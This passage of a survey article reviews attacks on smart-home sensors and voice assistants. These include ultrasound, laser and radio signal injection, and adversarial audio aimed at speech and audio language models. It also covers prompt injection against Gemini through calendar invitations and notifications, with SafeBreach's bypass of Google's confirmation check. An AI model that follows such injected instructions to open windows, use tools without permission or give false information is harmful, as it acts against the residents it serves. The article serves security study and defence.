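He and colleagues calculate changes to 200 UK-DALE readings at a time, taken six seconds apart, so the attacker needs about 20 minutes of data at once. They consider the method practical because the calculation takes milliseconds, but a live attacker would have to change each reading before the meter has taken the later ones. The 200-reading stretches also overlap, so each reading belongs to many of them. A live attacker can send only one value per reading, and the best change for one stretch may be wrong for the next.

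A similar problem arises with Wang and Srikantha's model, because at any minute 59 of its 60 inputs have already been sent. If the model were linear and all the inputs mattered equally, changing only the newest input would shift the prediction by a sixtieth of the largest possible amount. The attacker would have to choose each change before knowing what the household will do next.

This objection is weaker when nobody needs the prediction immediately. If a utility stores the day's readings and analyses them overnight, an intruder in its storage can edit a whole hour of readings while already knowing the later ones. Wang and Srikantha explicitly allow for tampering with stored data. The objection is also weaker for wearables, because they work with short stretches of data. The gait and UCI datasets use stretches of 128 readings, taken 50 times a second, so each covers 2.56 seconds. Malicious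 software on a phone could hold back that much data, alter all of it and send it on, and the delay would be acceptable for many services.

Live methods may not need future readings. *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (Zhang and Mustafa, 2026) simulates a home battery that charges and discharges in patterns resembling real appliances. The controller chooses each pattern from the current load, the time, the electricity price and the state of the battery. Across six recognition models it had not trained against, F1 scores fell by an average of 79% on UK-DALE and 80% on REDD. The purpose is again privacy, and the method changes the scene rather than the data path, because the battery really draws or supplies the electricity and the meter's readings are true. When the battery's capacity was halved from 8 to 4 kilowatt-hours, F1 scores on UK-DALE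 fell by only 42%.

An intruder on the data path could in principle add the same patterns to the readings without buying a battery. Zhang and Mustafa tested their method on recorded days against models that didn't adapt, and they acknowledge that real use would pose further difficulties, such as predicting the household's load. They cite a 2026 attack by Tokgoz and colleagues that generates its changes in real time. They also report that carefully selected changes work better than unstructured ones of the same total size.

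The attacker's access matters as much as timing. Singh and Sikdar assume that the attacker has tampered with the meter or broken its encryption, and has also compromised equipment such as a router. An attacker with that much control can often replace the whole record, which is simpler than calculating small changes to it. To hide a running furnace, they could replay an hour of readings from when it was off. A gait recognition service might accept a stolen recording of the owner walking. Small changes are worth the effort mainly when the altered readings must stay close to the real ones, for example so that the monthly total still matches the bill.

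The Matter relay would put an attacker where a live attack requires, because every reading passes through it on the way to the controller. Nino and colleagues measured delays of milliseconds but didn't test whether a controller or a resident would detect the relay holding readings back for seconds or minutes. An attacker who replaces a single reading with a false one doesn't need to hold readings back that long.

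## Signals that make a sensor report what did not happen

The attackers in the previous section changed readings after a sensor had taken them. An attacker can also make a sensor take a false reading by sending it an out-of-band signal.

### Where the false signal gets in

Most sensors have four main parts in a row. The transducer turns a physical effect into a weak electrical signal. In the tiny microphones of phones and smart speakers, for example, sound bends a thin membrane next to a fixed plate, which changes the gap between them and so the voltage. An amplifier strengthens this signal, and a filter removes frequencies the sensor doesn't need. An analogue-to-digital converter then turns the voltage into numbers.

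Each part of a sensor works as designed only within certain limits. *SoK*, a survey of security research by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), divides the signals that exploit those limits into two groups. Out-of-range signals are of the physical kind the sensor measures, but are too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as ultrasound aimed at a microphone. Cross-field signals are of a different physical kind, such as light aimed at a microphone.

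| Part | What can go wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transducer | It responds to another kind of energy, or vibrates strongly at its natural frequency (resonance) | Light or sound produces a false signal |
| Amplifier | Its output isn't exactly proportional to its input (nonlinearity), or reaches its maximum (saturation) | New frequencies or a constant error appear |
| Filter | It weakens unwanted frequencies but doesn't remove them | A strong enough signal gets through |
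| Converter | It measures too rarely to follow a fast signal (aliasing) | A fast vibration looks like a slow one |
| Wires between the parts | They act as antennas | Radio waves enter the circuit |

A single fault often produces only noise. An attacker usually needs a chain of faults to forge a believable reading. According to Xiao and colleagues, manufacturers mostly test sensors with the signals they are meant to measure, so these chains rarely show up in testing or in a component's data sheet.

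### Speech carried on ultrasound

People can't hear sounds above about 20 kHz, and a microphone's filter should remove them before the converter. Ultrasound can still deliver a voice command because the signal becomes distorted before it reaches the filter. If $x$ is the incoming signal, a slightly nonlinear microphone and amplifier produce

$$y = a_1x + a_2x^2$$

In a perfect component, $a_2$ would be zero. Now suppose an attacker takes a recording of speech, $m(t)$, and uses it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone of frequency $f$:

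$$x(t) = (1 + m(t))\cos(2\pi ft)$$

All the sound in $x$ lies close to $f$, so nobody in the room hears it. The term $a_1x$ stays at those high frequencies and the filter removes it. The squared term behaves differently, because the square of a cosine is half a constant plus half a cosine of twice the frequency:

$$a_2x^2 = \frac{a_2}{2}(1+m)^2 + \frac{a_2}{2}(1+m)^2\cos(4\pi ft)$$

The filter removes the second part, which lies near $2f$, and passes the first, which equals $\frac{a_2}{2}(1 + 2m + m^2)$. The first part contains a constant, the original speech $m$, and distortion from $m^2$. If the speech were a pure tone half as strong as the ultrasound carrying it, the distortion would be a tone at twice the pitch and one eighth the strength of the recovered speech.

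In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) turned this effect into an attack on voice assistants. They first compared recordings of the word "Hey", using a score for how much two recordings differ in features that speech recognition commonly relies on. A recording of the word played aloud by a phone scored 3.1, and one delivered by ultrasound scored 7.6. Recognition software, which has to cope with echoes and cheap microphones, typically accepts scores below 8, so it still accepts the forged speech.

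They then tested 16 device models with seven speech recognition systems, and the attack worked on nearly all of them. They counted a command as successful only if the software got every word right. An Amazon Echo responded to its wake word and "open the back door" from 165 cm. The longest distance was 175 cm, for an iPhone 4s, while an iPhone 6 Plus woke up only at 2 cm and didn't accept the command. An Apple Watch carried out "turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise but only 30% of the time in street noise. A portable transmitter built around a phone reached 27 cm. Song and Mittal at Princeton University were sending inaudible commands to an Echo and an Android phone at about the same time, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019).

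The squared term helps explain the short range, because the strength of the recovered speech depends on the square of the ultrasound's strength. In open air, doubling the distance roughly halves the strength of any sound, so the recovered speech falls to about a quarter. Air also absorbs ultrasound. Raising the power can extend the range, but loudspeakers are nonlinear too, so a powerful one starts to emit the hidden command as audible speech. A later team reduced this leakage by splitting the command into narrow frequency bands and playing them through 61 speakers, which extended the range to 7.6 metres.

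An additional filter in front of the amplifier would weaken the ultrasound before the distortion occurs. *MetaGuardian* (2025) notes that modifying commercial microphones and attaching external filters are both difficult in practice.

### Ultrasound through a table

Even objects lying on a table can block ultrasound in air. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sends it through the table instead. The attacker hides a small transmitter under the tabletop, and its vibrations carry the command through the table to a phone lying on it. An earlier attack, SurfingAttack, used the same route but did not account for dispersion. In a solid plate, high frequencies travel faster than low ones, so the parts of a command arrive at slightly different times and blur together. *SUAD* approximates the speed as rising with the square root of the frequency.

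The system estimates the phone's distance from the sound it makes when someone puts it down. A neural network then generates a command in an imitation of the owner's voice, altered to offset the distortion expected at that distance. On six phone models, the median success rate was at least 89.8% for waking the assistant and 82.8% for getting it to carry out a command. SurfingAttack's median rate for waking the assistant was no higher than 74%. The distance at which the new attack still worked half the time ranged from 113 to 158 cm, depending on the table's material, compared with 45 to 110 cm for SurfingAttack.

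The phones included a Samsung Galaxy S24, so the weakness that DolphinAttack exploited in 2017 was still present in a phone sold in 2024. The results may be worse on an unfamiliar table, because the training data covered the same materials as the tests. Liu and colleagues didn't test smart speakers. The distance would be easier to measure with a speaker that stays in one place, but the speaker's feet and housing might also absorb some of the vibration. The attacker has to enter the home once to hide the equipment, and needs a recording of the owner's voice to pass a phone's voice check.

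### Light that a microphone records as sound

A laser can inject a command from much farther away. The attacker makes the beam's brightness follow the speech:

$$L(t) = L_0 + k\,m(t)$$

The constant $L_0$ is necessary because brightness can't be negative, and $k$ sets how strongly the speech varies the brightness. A microphone's output follows these variations roughly in proportion, so this attack doesn't depend on a squared term. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) sent a pure tone this way in *Light Commands*, and the microphone's output reproduced the tone without noticeable distortion.

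Researchers opened a microphone to find out why it responds to light. The signal was strongest when they shone the laser at the chip beside the membrane, where light produces an electric current that the circuit processes like a signal from the membrane. After they covered the chip with opaque resin, light on the chip no longer had any effect, but light on the membrane still did. They concluded that there was a second effect, probably that flickering light makes the membrane vibrate. Xiao and colleagues describe this effect as light turning into heat, heat into movement, and movement into voltage.

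In later papers, Xiao and colleagues put the range at 25 metres, while Liu and colleagues put it at 110. The original paper supports 110. With a laser no stronger than an ordinary pointer, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus accepted commands along the whole length of a 110-metre corridor, so their true limit could be higher. An ecobee 4 thermostat, which has Amazon's Alexa built in, accepted them from 70 metres. The 25-metre figure comes only from a separate test of the less sensitive Google Home Mini with a stronger laser. At that distance, success ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the command, and at 27 metres nothing worked. Even with the stronger laser, the limits for phones and a tablet were between 5 and 20 metres.

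In the corridor, the microphones faced the beam directly. Sugawara and colleagues also tried a more realistic arrangement, with a Google Home upright on a fourth-floor windowsill and the laser in a bell tower 75 metres away. The laser delivered the command through a closed double-glazed window, although the wind shook the beam. Every device they tested had several microphones and the laser hit only one, so the assistants evidently accepted commands that reached a single microphone.

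The smart speakers also accepted security-critical commands in unfamiliar voices, and a spoken PIN gave limited protection. One smart lock set no limit on wrong codes, so a program that spoke a new code every 13 seconds could try all the four-digit ones in 36 hours, and it did unlock the door. Phones checked for the owner's voice only in the wake word, and the researchers found a synthetic voice that passed on each of the four phones and tablets. These tests date from 2019, and voice checks may have improved since. Xiao and colleagues write that ultrasonic replays don't easily pass modern speaker verification, but the cloned voices of Liu and colleagues make that less reassuring.

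Attackers can use ultrasound or laser light to send a microphone a command in ordinary words, which the speech model then transcribes correctly. This kind of attack forges the microphone's reading, unlike one that uses sounds crafted to make the speech model mishear.

### Radio waves and temperature readings

Many temperature sensors produce a voltage so small that an amplifier has to enlarge it before the converter can measure it. The wire from the sensor to the amplifier can also pick up radio waves, especially if it is about a quarter as long as the wave. If the wave adds a voltage $V\cos(2\pi ft)$ at the amplifier's input, the squared term from the microphone example gives

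$$a_2V^2\cos^2(2\pi ft) = \frac{a_2V^2}{2} + \frac{a_2V^2}{2}\cos(4\pi ft)$$

The filter can remove the fast second part, but no filter after the amplifier can separate the constant first part from the real signal, because a sensor in a room with a steady temperature also produces a constant voltage. Engineers call the creation of this constant part rectification.

In *Trick or Heat?* (2019), Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues used rectification to control temperature readings. In real circuits, some radio frequencies raised the reading and others lowered it, and the transmitter's power determined the size of the change. From a metre away, they made one sensor's temperature graph spell "HI". The table gives results for some of the complete products they tested. A dash means they reported no value.

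| Product | Largest rise at 10 cm | Largest fall at 10 cm | Greatest distance for a 0.5 °C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkbird ITC-100RH controller | over 80.9 °C | – | 16.2 m (estimated) |
| Inkbird ITC-100VH controller | over 78 °C | – | 11.5 m (estimated) |
| Inkbird ITC-1000F controller | – | 10.6 °C | 0.9 m |
| Infant incubator | 58.4 °C | 15.9 °C | 5.8 m (estimated) |
| Laboratory oven | 42.4 °C | 2.8 °C | 3.3 m |
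| Laboratory refrigerator-incubator | 0.9 °C | 3.3 °C | 0.6 m |
| 3D printer | 10 °C | – | 0.25 m |

The false readings changed the actual temperature in the incubator. It heated its cabin to 38.5 °C when the attack lowered the measured skin temperature, and the cabin cooled to 29 °C when the attack raised the measurement. Neither change set off an alarm. The transmitter also shifted the reading by several degrees from the next room, through a wall 15 cm thick.

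The longest distances are less certain because the test room was too small to measure them, so Tu and colleagues calculated them by assuming that the error falls with the square of the distance. The ITC-100RH's reading rose by 32.9 °C at 2 metres, from which they calculated an error of 0.5 °C at 16.2 metres. But at short range, the incubator's error fell more slowly than the formula predicts. It dropped by about half between 1 and 2 metres, from 8.5 °C to 4.2 °C, instead of falling to a quarter.

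Tu and colleagues didn't test a home thermostat. The closest products they tested were the Inkbird controllers, consumer devices that switch heating or cooling equipment. These measure temperature with a probe on a cable, and the cable makes a good antenna. A wall thermostat usually has its sensor inside the case. The researchers say that products with internal sensors may be less susceptible. The refrigerator-incubator fits that pattern, but the laboratory oven doesn't, because its internal sensor was badly affected despite metal panels and foil around most of the wire. A thermostat's plastic case would give its sensor less protection than the oven's metal did.

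Knowing the type of sensor isn't enough to predict how a device will respond either. The ITC-100RH measures the electrical resistance of a metal, and its reading shifted more than any other in the table. But when the researchers connected a sensor of the same type to a different amplifier board, they found no stable shift from a distance. Someone would have to test a particular thermostat to know how it responds.

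An error of half a degree would also matter much less in a living room than in an incubator. If the square rule holds, an attacker would have to be about 2.4 times closer to cause a 3 °C error. The attack's range would fall from 16.2 metres to 6.6 metres for the ITC-100RH, and from 0.9 metres to less than 40 cm for the ITC-1000F.

A successful attack could be hard to see on the thermostat. Suppose the setpoint is 20 °C and a radio wave adds 3 °C to every reading. The heating stops when the room is only at 17 °C, but the display shows the expected 20 °C. In the price attack on Squid, by contrast, residents could see that the setpoint had changed. False temperature readings could also mislead a model that learns how fast the house warms up.

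### Sound that a motion sensor records as movement

Sound at the right pitch makes the tiny weight inside a fitness band's accelerometer vibrate. This vibration is much faster than any human movement, but aliasing can slow it down. If the converter takes $f_s$ samples a second, a vibration of frequency $f$ appears at

$$f_{\text{apparent}} = |f - kf_s|$$

where $k$ is the whole number that brings $kf_s$ closest to $f$. At 50 samples a second, a vibration of 3,002 cycles a second looks like 2 cycles a second (with $k = 60$), which is about the rhythm of walking. These figures are illustrative.

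In 2017, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers for their paper *WALNUT*. Sound could shift the output of 75% of them and let the researchers control the output of 65%. They used a $5 speaker to add steps to a Fitbit's count while nobody was walking. They also made one sensor's output spell "WALNUT" in a graph, according to TechRadar's *Sound waves could potentially be used to hack our gadgets*.

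An attacker who can make a sensor's output draw letters may also be able to imitate the sharp peak and stillness of a fall, but the imitation would still have to deceive the fall detector's model. Making a band count false steps is easier because it only takes a regular rhythm. Someone who can pick up the band can do this even more easily by shaking it.

### Which of these attacks are practical in a home

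Xiao and colleagues rated published sensor attacks by range, equipment cost, size and how much the attacker must know about the sensor. The table combines their ratings with the original measurements where these are more precise.

| Attack | Longest range | Equipment | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound at a microphone | About 20 m | Mostly under $1,000, but longer range needs bulkier equipment | None about the particular sensor |
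| Laser at a microphone | At least 110 m | $1,000 to $5,000, with a tripod at long range | Position of the microphone opening |
| Sound at a motion sensor | 7.7 m | Usually an audio amplifier, which is hard to carry | The sensor's natural frequency |
| Radio waves at a temperature sensor | 3.3 m measured, 16.2 m estimated | Over $10,000, fixed in place | Frequencies that the circuit picks up |

Some of these ratings overstate what an attacker can do. Xiao and colleagues list the temperature attack among those with a demonstrated range of more than 10 metres, but all the distances above 10 metres in *Trick or Heat?* are estimates. They also say that ultrasonic attacks require no knowledge of the sensor, because every microphone is nonlinear. But in tests by Zhang and colleagues, some devices responded across a wide band of ultrasound and others only at a few frequencies, so an attacker would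 do much better after practising on the same model of device.

In *SoK*, Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 studies of electromagnetic attacks and defences. Most of the attacks required physical access or being close to the target, and many used large equipment. The review found little evidence for researchers' common assumption that better amplifiers and antennas would increase the range. Household devices were the most common targets, which Jiang and colleagues attribute largely to how easily researchers can obtain them and take them apart. The number of successful attacks on home products is therefore a poor guide to how often burglars or stalkers would use such attacks. Controlling a reading precisely is harder than disrupting it, and usually requires practice on an identical device.

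The laser is the most practical of the four for a stranger outside. It works through glass, costs less than the radio equipment, and can open a door if the assistant controls the lock. The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone opening, so the laser may reach a speaker on a windowsill but not one in a hallway. Aiming at the small opening from another building also takes patience, and the speaker's lights and spoken replies could reveal the attack.

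Ultrasound attacks suit someone who can enter the room or leave a transmitter there, such as a guest. Radio waves can pass through walls, so the most likely attacker on a thermostat is a neighbour in the next flat, but the attack would only make the room cold or raise the heating bill. Tu and colleagues suggest that a portable transmitter the size of a walkie-talkie could replace their laboratory equipment, though they didn't build one.

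People who live in the home rarely need these signals, because they can say "unlock the door" aloud, turn the thermostat down in the app or put a warm lamp beside it. An inaudible command helps them only when someone else is close enough to hear a spoken one.

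## Speech and text that misdirect home assistants

Besides forging speech with ultrasound or laser light, attackers can exploit the software that interprets an assistant's input. They can play a sound that people hear as noise but a speech model recognizes as a command, or send a written message that the assistant follows as if it came from the owner.

### From a sound to an action

A smart speaker constantly runs a small model that only checks for the wake word, such as "Alexa". When the model detects it, the speaker records what follows and usually sends the recording to the manufacturer's servers, where a larger model turns the speech into text. A traditional speech recogniser removes silence and frequencies that people can't hear, reduces the rest to features, matches the features to the sounds of speech, and picks the most probable sequence of words (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, *GhostPrefix*,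 2026). Newer recognisers, such as OpenAI's Whisper, do most of this in a single neural network.

Older assistants compared the transcript of a request with a list of requests that their developers had foreseen. Some simple devices skipped transcription and sorted each sound into one of a few commands. Newer assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini, pass the request to a language model. If someone says "it's freezing in here", an older assistant may find no match, while a language model can infer that it should turn up the heating.

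*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Gemini turns a request into an action on a device. A main language model plans the tasks and hands each one to an agent, a component with its own tools. The Google Home agent can control lights, thermostats and locks, and other agents read the user's calendar and email. The main model starts an agent by writing a short text that names the tool and the action, which ordinary software then carries out.

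Some recent models, called audio language models, encode a recording directly and process it alongside any text, so they don't need a transcript. Transcribing first causes delay and loses information about the sound, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*.

Language models make home assistants harder to attack in one way and easier in another. To fool a device that recognises ten commands, a sound only has to make the model mistake one command for another. To make a modern recogniser transcribe "open the garage", the sound has to produce every word correctly. But an assistant built on a language model can combine several steps and also reads text written by strangers, whereas the older device can only carry out commands on its list.

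### A sound computed to be misheard

A speech model predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives each possible next token a probability, based on the sound $x$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole command $c$ with $n$ tokens is the product

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(c_i \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

Suppose a command has six tokens and the attacker has raised the probability of each to 0.9. A model that samples tokens at these probabilities would produce the full command 53% of the time. With 0.99 for each token, it would do so 94% of the time.

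The attacker can raise all these probabilities together with the gradient step that Goodfellow and colleagues used on images of digits, after two changes:

$$x' = x - e \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, c))$$

The attacker's command $c$ replaces the right answer, and the minus sign makes each step reduce the error, which brings the model's output closer to the command. As with images, the attacker repeats the step within a fixed limit, in this case on loudness. Four seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second gives the attacker 64,000 numbers to adjust.

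Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, applied this method to Qwen2-Audio, an open audio language model from Alibaba. They presented the study at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. The researchers computed noises to make the model output three phrases: "Hey Qwen", a request to delete calendar events and a request to send money. The noises lasted two or four seconds, with a maximum amplitude of 1% or 10% of full scale. For all 12 combinations of phrase, duration and amplitude, the model produced the exact phrase ten times out of ten.

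The researchers got these perfect scores under favourable conditions. They had full knowledge of the model and fed the noise straight into it as data. They counted an attack as successful when the model's output matched the phrase, so the test didn't show an assistant deleting anything or making a payment. They also acknowledge that they didn't include a real wake-word detector. In a smart speaker that detector is a separate model, and noise computed for the large model may have no effect on it. The attacker would have to fool both models or wait until a resident wakes the speaker.

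### What a room does to the sound

An attacker in or near a home usually has to play the sound through a loudspeaker, and what the microphone records is then different from what the attacker computed:

$$r = h * x + u + n$$

Here $r$ is the recording, $h$ the room's pattern of echoes, $u$ anything a resident is saying and $n$ other noise. The star stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of the sound. An echo that travels 3.4 metres farther than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later. At 16,000 samples a second, this mixes each carefully chosen sample with the one intended for 160 samples later. The loudspeaker and microphone also strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. Distance makes all of this worse, because the direct sound fades while the echoes and noise in the room remain.

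The usual remedy is to compute a sound that works on average across many different conditions:

$$\min_x \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\theta,\; h_k * x + n_k,\; c)$$

Each $k$ is a simulated room with its own echoes and noise. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) varied the simulated room's size, echo time, and loudspeaker and microphone positions. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) optimised its sounds across more than 700 simulated rooms at once, including some with a curtain along one wall.

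Sadasivan and colleagues measured how much such preparation matters by playing a noise on a laptop, recording it with an iPhone 15 and feeding the recording into Qwen2-Audio. The noise never worked without preparation, or when prepared only for shifts in time and background noise. Preparing it for shifts in time and the random loss of frequency bands made it succeed 70% of the time, and adding background noise to the preparation raised this to 100%. Each figure comes from only ten outputs, though, and the study doesn't report the distance between the laptop and the phone. The noise was also allowed to be up to ten times as strong as the faintest one that had worked when fed in directly.

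Sadasivan and colleagues found that the recorded noise stopped working when they changed its sample rate by 20% in either direction, although the original file still worked after the same change. Compressing the recording with a neural codec, which encodes sound in far less data, also stopped the attack at every setting they tried. A home assistant that compresses speech before sending it to a server might therefore block some attacks by accident. But attackers can prepare for compression just as they prepare for echoes. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to survive it.

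*GhostPrefix* reports a much smaller drop in success when the attack is played over the air. The attack uses a reusable sound of about one second, made to resemble a notification tone, a car horn or the hum of a ventilation system. The sound precedes the user's speech and works whatever the user says. The first version makes the recogniser add the attacker's phrase before the user's words, and the second replaces the whole transcript with the attacker's text. Across 13 open-source speech recognition models, the first version succeeded 97.6% of the time with digital input and 91.5% over the air, while the second succeeded 93.4% and 89.5% of the time, respectively. In a case study with voice assistants, the false transcripts also affected the assistants' responses.

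The attacker doesn't have to know what the user will say, but the sound has to come at the start of the recording. People often make their request right after the wake word, which would leave little time for a one-second sound. *GhostPrefix* suggests playing the sound repeatedly from a nearby loudspeaker, but many of the repeats would presumably come too early or in the middle of a sentence.

Disrupting an assistant's transcription of its owner's speech is easier than planting a command, because any wrong transcript will do. When Sadasivan and colleagues added their stronger noise directly to 2,000 speech clips, 63% of the model's responses passed their threshold for disruption, compared with 17% for random noise of similar strength. An attacker would need only this kind of disruption to stop a resident from calling for help by voice, although a loud radio might also work.

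Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) also studied garbled speech in *Room for Error*. They argue that earlier research has neglected how room geometry affects an attack and how easily people could detect it. They combined real-world tests with a simulator to run more than 8 million evaluations on Whisper and wav2vec, another speech recognition model. Taking acoustics into account increased the word error rate by up to 94.5% in relative terms, which would raise an error rate of 20% to about 39%. They also propose measuring separately how noticeable a sound is at its source and how well it works at the victim's microphone. A sound that is faint when it reaches a smart speaker could be obvious to someone next to the loudspeaker playing it.

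The results from Cullen and colleagues and from Sadasivan and colleagues concern models that anyone can download, without the wake-word detectors, multiple microphones and noise reduction of a smart speaker. Those parts might block an attack, but neither group reports a test on a commercial home product, so the studies can't show how often.

### Instructions hidden in a recording

An attacker can avoid problems with echo and distance if the victim gives the assistant an audio file. Chen and colleagues studied this case with an attack called AudioHijack. A user might ask an audio language model to summarise a meeting or identify a song, without knowing that an attacker has altered the recording. The attacker can't see or change the user's request.

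The attack changes the sound so that the model's answer begins with text the attacker has chosen, such as the line that starts a tool. The model doesn't need to recognise any hidden words. The surrounding software then runs the tool because it can't distinguish this line from one the model wrote in response to the user's request.

The main difficulty is that the attacker doesn't know the user's request, which also affects the model's answer. Chen and colleagues therefore optimised each recording against 100 different requests and tested it on 100 new ones. They also added a term to the optimisation that rewarded sounds for shifting the model's attention from the user's words to the recording. Attention determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. On one model, recordings optimised for a single request induced the intended behaviour 18% to 65% of the time with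 new requests, compared with more than 77% for those optimised for many requests.

In tests on 13 open models, the attack's average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%. Both ends of that range come from the tests of unauthorised tool use, which covered only the three models that could use tools. For the five other kinds of misbehaviour, such as refusing requests or spreading false information, the averages ranged from 84% to 94%. SpeechGPT was much more resistant, with success rates of 15% to 42%. It represents all audio with only 1,000 tokens, while two similar models have more than 16,300, so the attacker has fewer sounds to choose from.

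Chen and colleagues also attacked three commercial voice agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI through their APIs. They prepared the recordings on open versions of the models. For Voxtral Small, they used recordings prepared on a smaller related model with the same audio encoder but a different language model.

| Behaviour induced | Phi-4 (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
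|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting that it can't process audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Giving false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Giving the attacker's web link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopting a different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Using a tool without permission | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These percentages apply to 50 recordings per behaviour that had already worked on the local model. An attacker could make the same selection before sending anything to a victim, so the selection is realistic, but the percentages don't measure how often a newly made recording would succeed. The lower results for Voxtral Small fit the earlier evidence that attacks transfer less well between less similar models.

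Chen and colleagues tested models with tools that could search the web, download a file, list calendar events and send an email, but not unlock a door or change the heating. They didn't test a smart speaker or any other finished device. The attack made the models produce a precisely formatted tool call at least as easily as an ordinary sentence asking for the same thing, so it would probably also work on a home assistant that called its devices in the same way.

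No human listeners tested the claim that people can't perceive the changes. The method spreads the changes out to resemble a room's natural echo, and the altered recordings scored well on computed measures of sound quality. But the researchers compared each one with a version of the original that already had echo added.

The attack succeeds less often in longer recordings. Altering 15 seconds of audio worked 97% of the time in a one-minute recording, but 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the success rate to 89%. A podcast or a long video could therefore carry the attack as a file, but these tests don't show whether it would still work when a television played it across a living room.

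Attackers can also send spoken instructions to an assistant through the air without optimizing the audio against its model. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) played such instructions while the user was talking. Some of their ten methods used ultrasound, and others distorted the speech until it resembled noise. The rest left the speech audible but harder for the user to follow, for example by speeding it up or using a foreign language. The attacker also worded the instruction to sound like an update to the current task.

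*Piggybacking on Perception* tested 11 assistants in a simulated environment that recorded which tools each one called, in scenarios that included smart-home control. The attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro 69.1% of the time on average. The paper notes that a tool call in the simulation doesn't prove a real product would carry out the same action. Selected attacks also worked on a commercial Doubao AI smartphone, which is closer to a finished product than the models in the other audio studies but is not a home device.

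### Instructions in invitations and notifications

Prompt injection is easiest to carry out through text, because the attacker needs neither a loudspeaker nor a model to test the attack on. When a resident asks Gemini about this week's events, the main model passes the question to the calendar agent, which returns the event titles, and these become part of the conversation. If an attacker has sent an invitation with an instruction in its title, the main model may follow the instruction as though the resident had given it.

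Gemini's design made this harder because only the main model could start another agent, so the calendar agent couldn't contact Google Home by itself. But the calendar agent's output still went back to the main model. Nassi and colleagues used delayed tool invocation, a technique that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had published earlier. The calendar event's title contained instructions for the main model to wait until the user next made an ordinary reply, and then act. The action then appeared to follow from something the user had said.

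One of the three researchers, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, looked for a way around Google's fixes and described it in the company's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026). Both studies attacked the commercial assistant and used it to operate devices in a home.

| | Nassi and colleagues (calendar) | SafeBreach (notifications) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker puts the text | The title of a calendar invitation | A message that triggers a phone notification, for example from WhatsApp, Slack or SMS |
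| What the user does | Asks about upcoming events, then thanks the assistant | Asks for notifications, then answers "yes" to a harmless question |
| Home devices affected | Windows, boiler, lights | Windows, boiler, lights |
| Reported to Google | 22 February 2025 | 17 August 2025 |
| Google's fixes | More requests for confirmation, stricter handling of links, classifiers that look for injected instructions | Improved classifiers, which Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 |

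The calendar attack requires little skill. The attacker needs the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar must accept the invitation. Users can restrict their calendars to invitations from known senders, but a former partner or colleague in their contacts could still send one. On a scale they adapted from the car industry, Nassi and colleagues rated opening the windows as a critical risk, because someone could climb in or photograph the residents, and switching on the boiler or lights as a high risk. Their evidence consists of recorded demonstrations on their own accounts, which show that the attacks are possible but not how reliably they would work against other people.

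By the time of the notification study, Google had blocked delayed instructions of this kind, and Gemini refused them in every attempt. Yair then noticed that Gemini would open the window if it had asked the user for permission and the user had said yes. Google hadn't told him how its check worked, but he inferred from trial and error that it tested whether the assistant's last output and the user's reply made sense together.

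The new attack, which SafeBreach calls Fake Context Alignment, made the assistant ask for permission in a form that the check would count but the user wouldn't notice. One version asked in a language the user didn't understand, and another asked in on-screen text that the assistant didn't read aloud. Each version also asked something harmless in the user's own language. The user answered that question, and the check treated the answer as consent to open the window. The attack is easier by voice than by typing because Gemini turns on the microphone after asking a question, and someone who is cooking or driving may never look at the screen.

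Some of the effects could outlast the conversation. SafeBreach used the same method to make Gemini store a false name for the user and schedule a task that read out recent messages every evening. To undo these changes, the user has to find and remove the stored entry or task as well as delete the attacker's message. This isn't poisoning in the usual sense, because the model's parameters don't change. SafeBreach says Gemini's memory belongs to the user's whole account, so a message received on a phone could later affect a smart speaker, but it presents this as a possibility rather than a test result.

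TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that Google made the second fix on its own servers and that researchers found no sign of anyone using the attack outside the laboratory. The fixes appear to have stopped the published attacks. But the attacks in the second study got past defences Google had built in response to the first, and a classifier that recognises known kinds of injected text may miss a new one. Asking users to confirm a risky action protects them only if they notice the question.

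### Why the assistant can't tell who is speaking

Attacks through sound and through text both succeed because the model cannot reliably tell who is speaking. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agents have retrieved as one long sequence of tokens. The software that assembles the sequence can label where each part came from, but the labels are also tokens, and an attacker can write text that imitates them. *Fake Context Alignment* (Paganini, 2026) notes that similar risks can arise whenever a voice assistant processes its user's commands and untrusted content through the same system.

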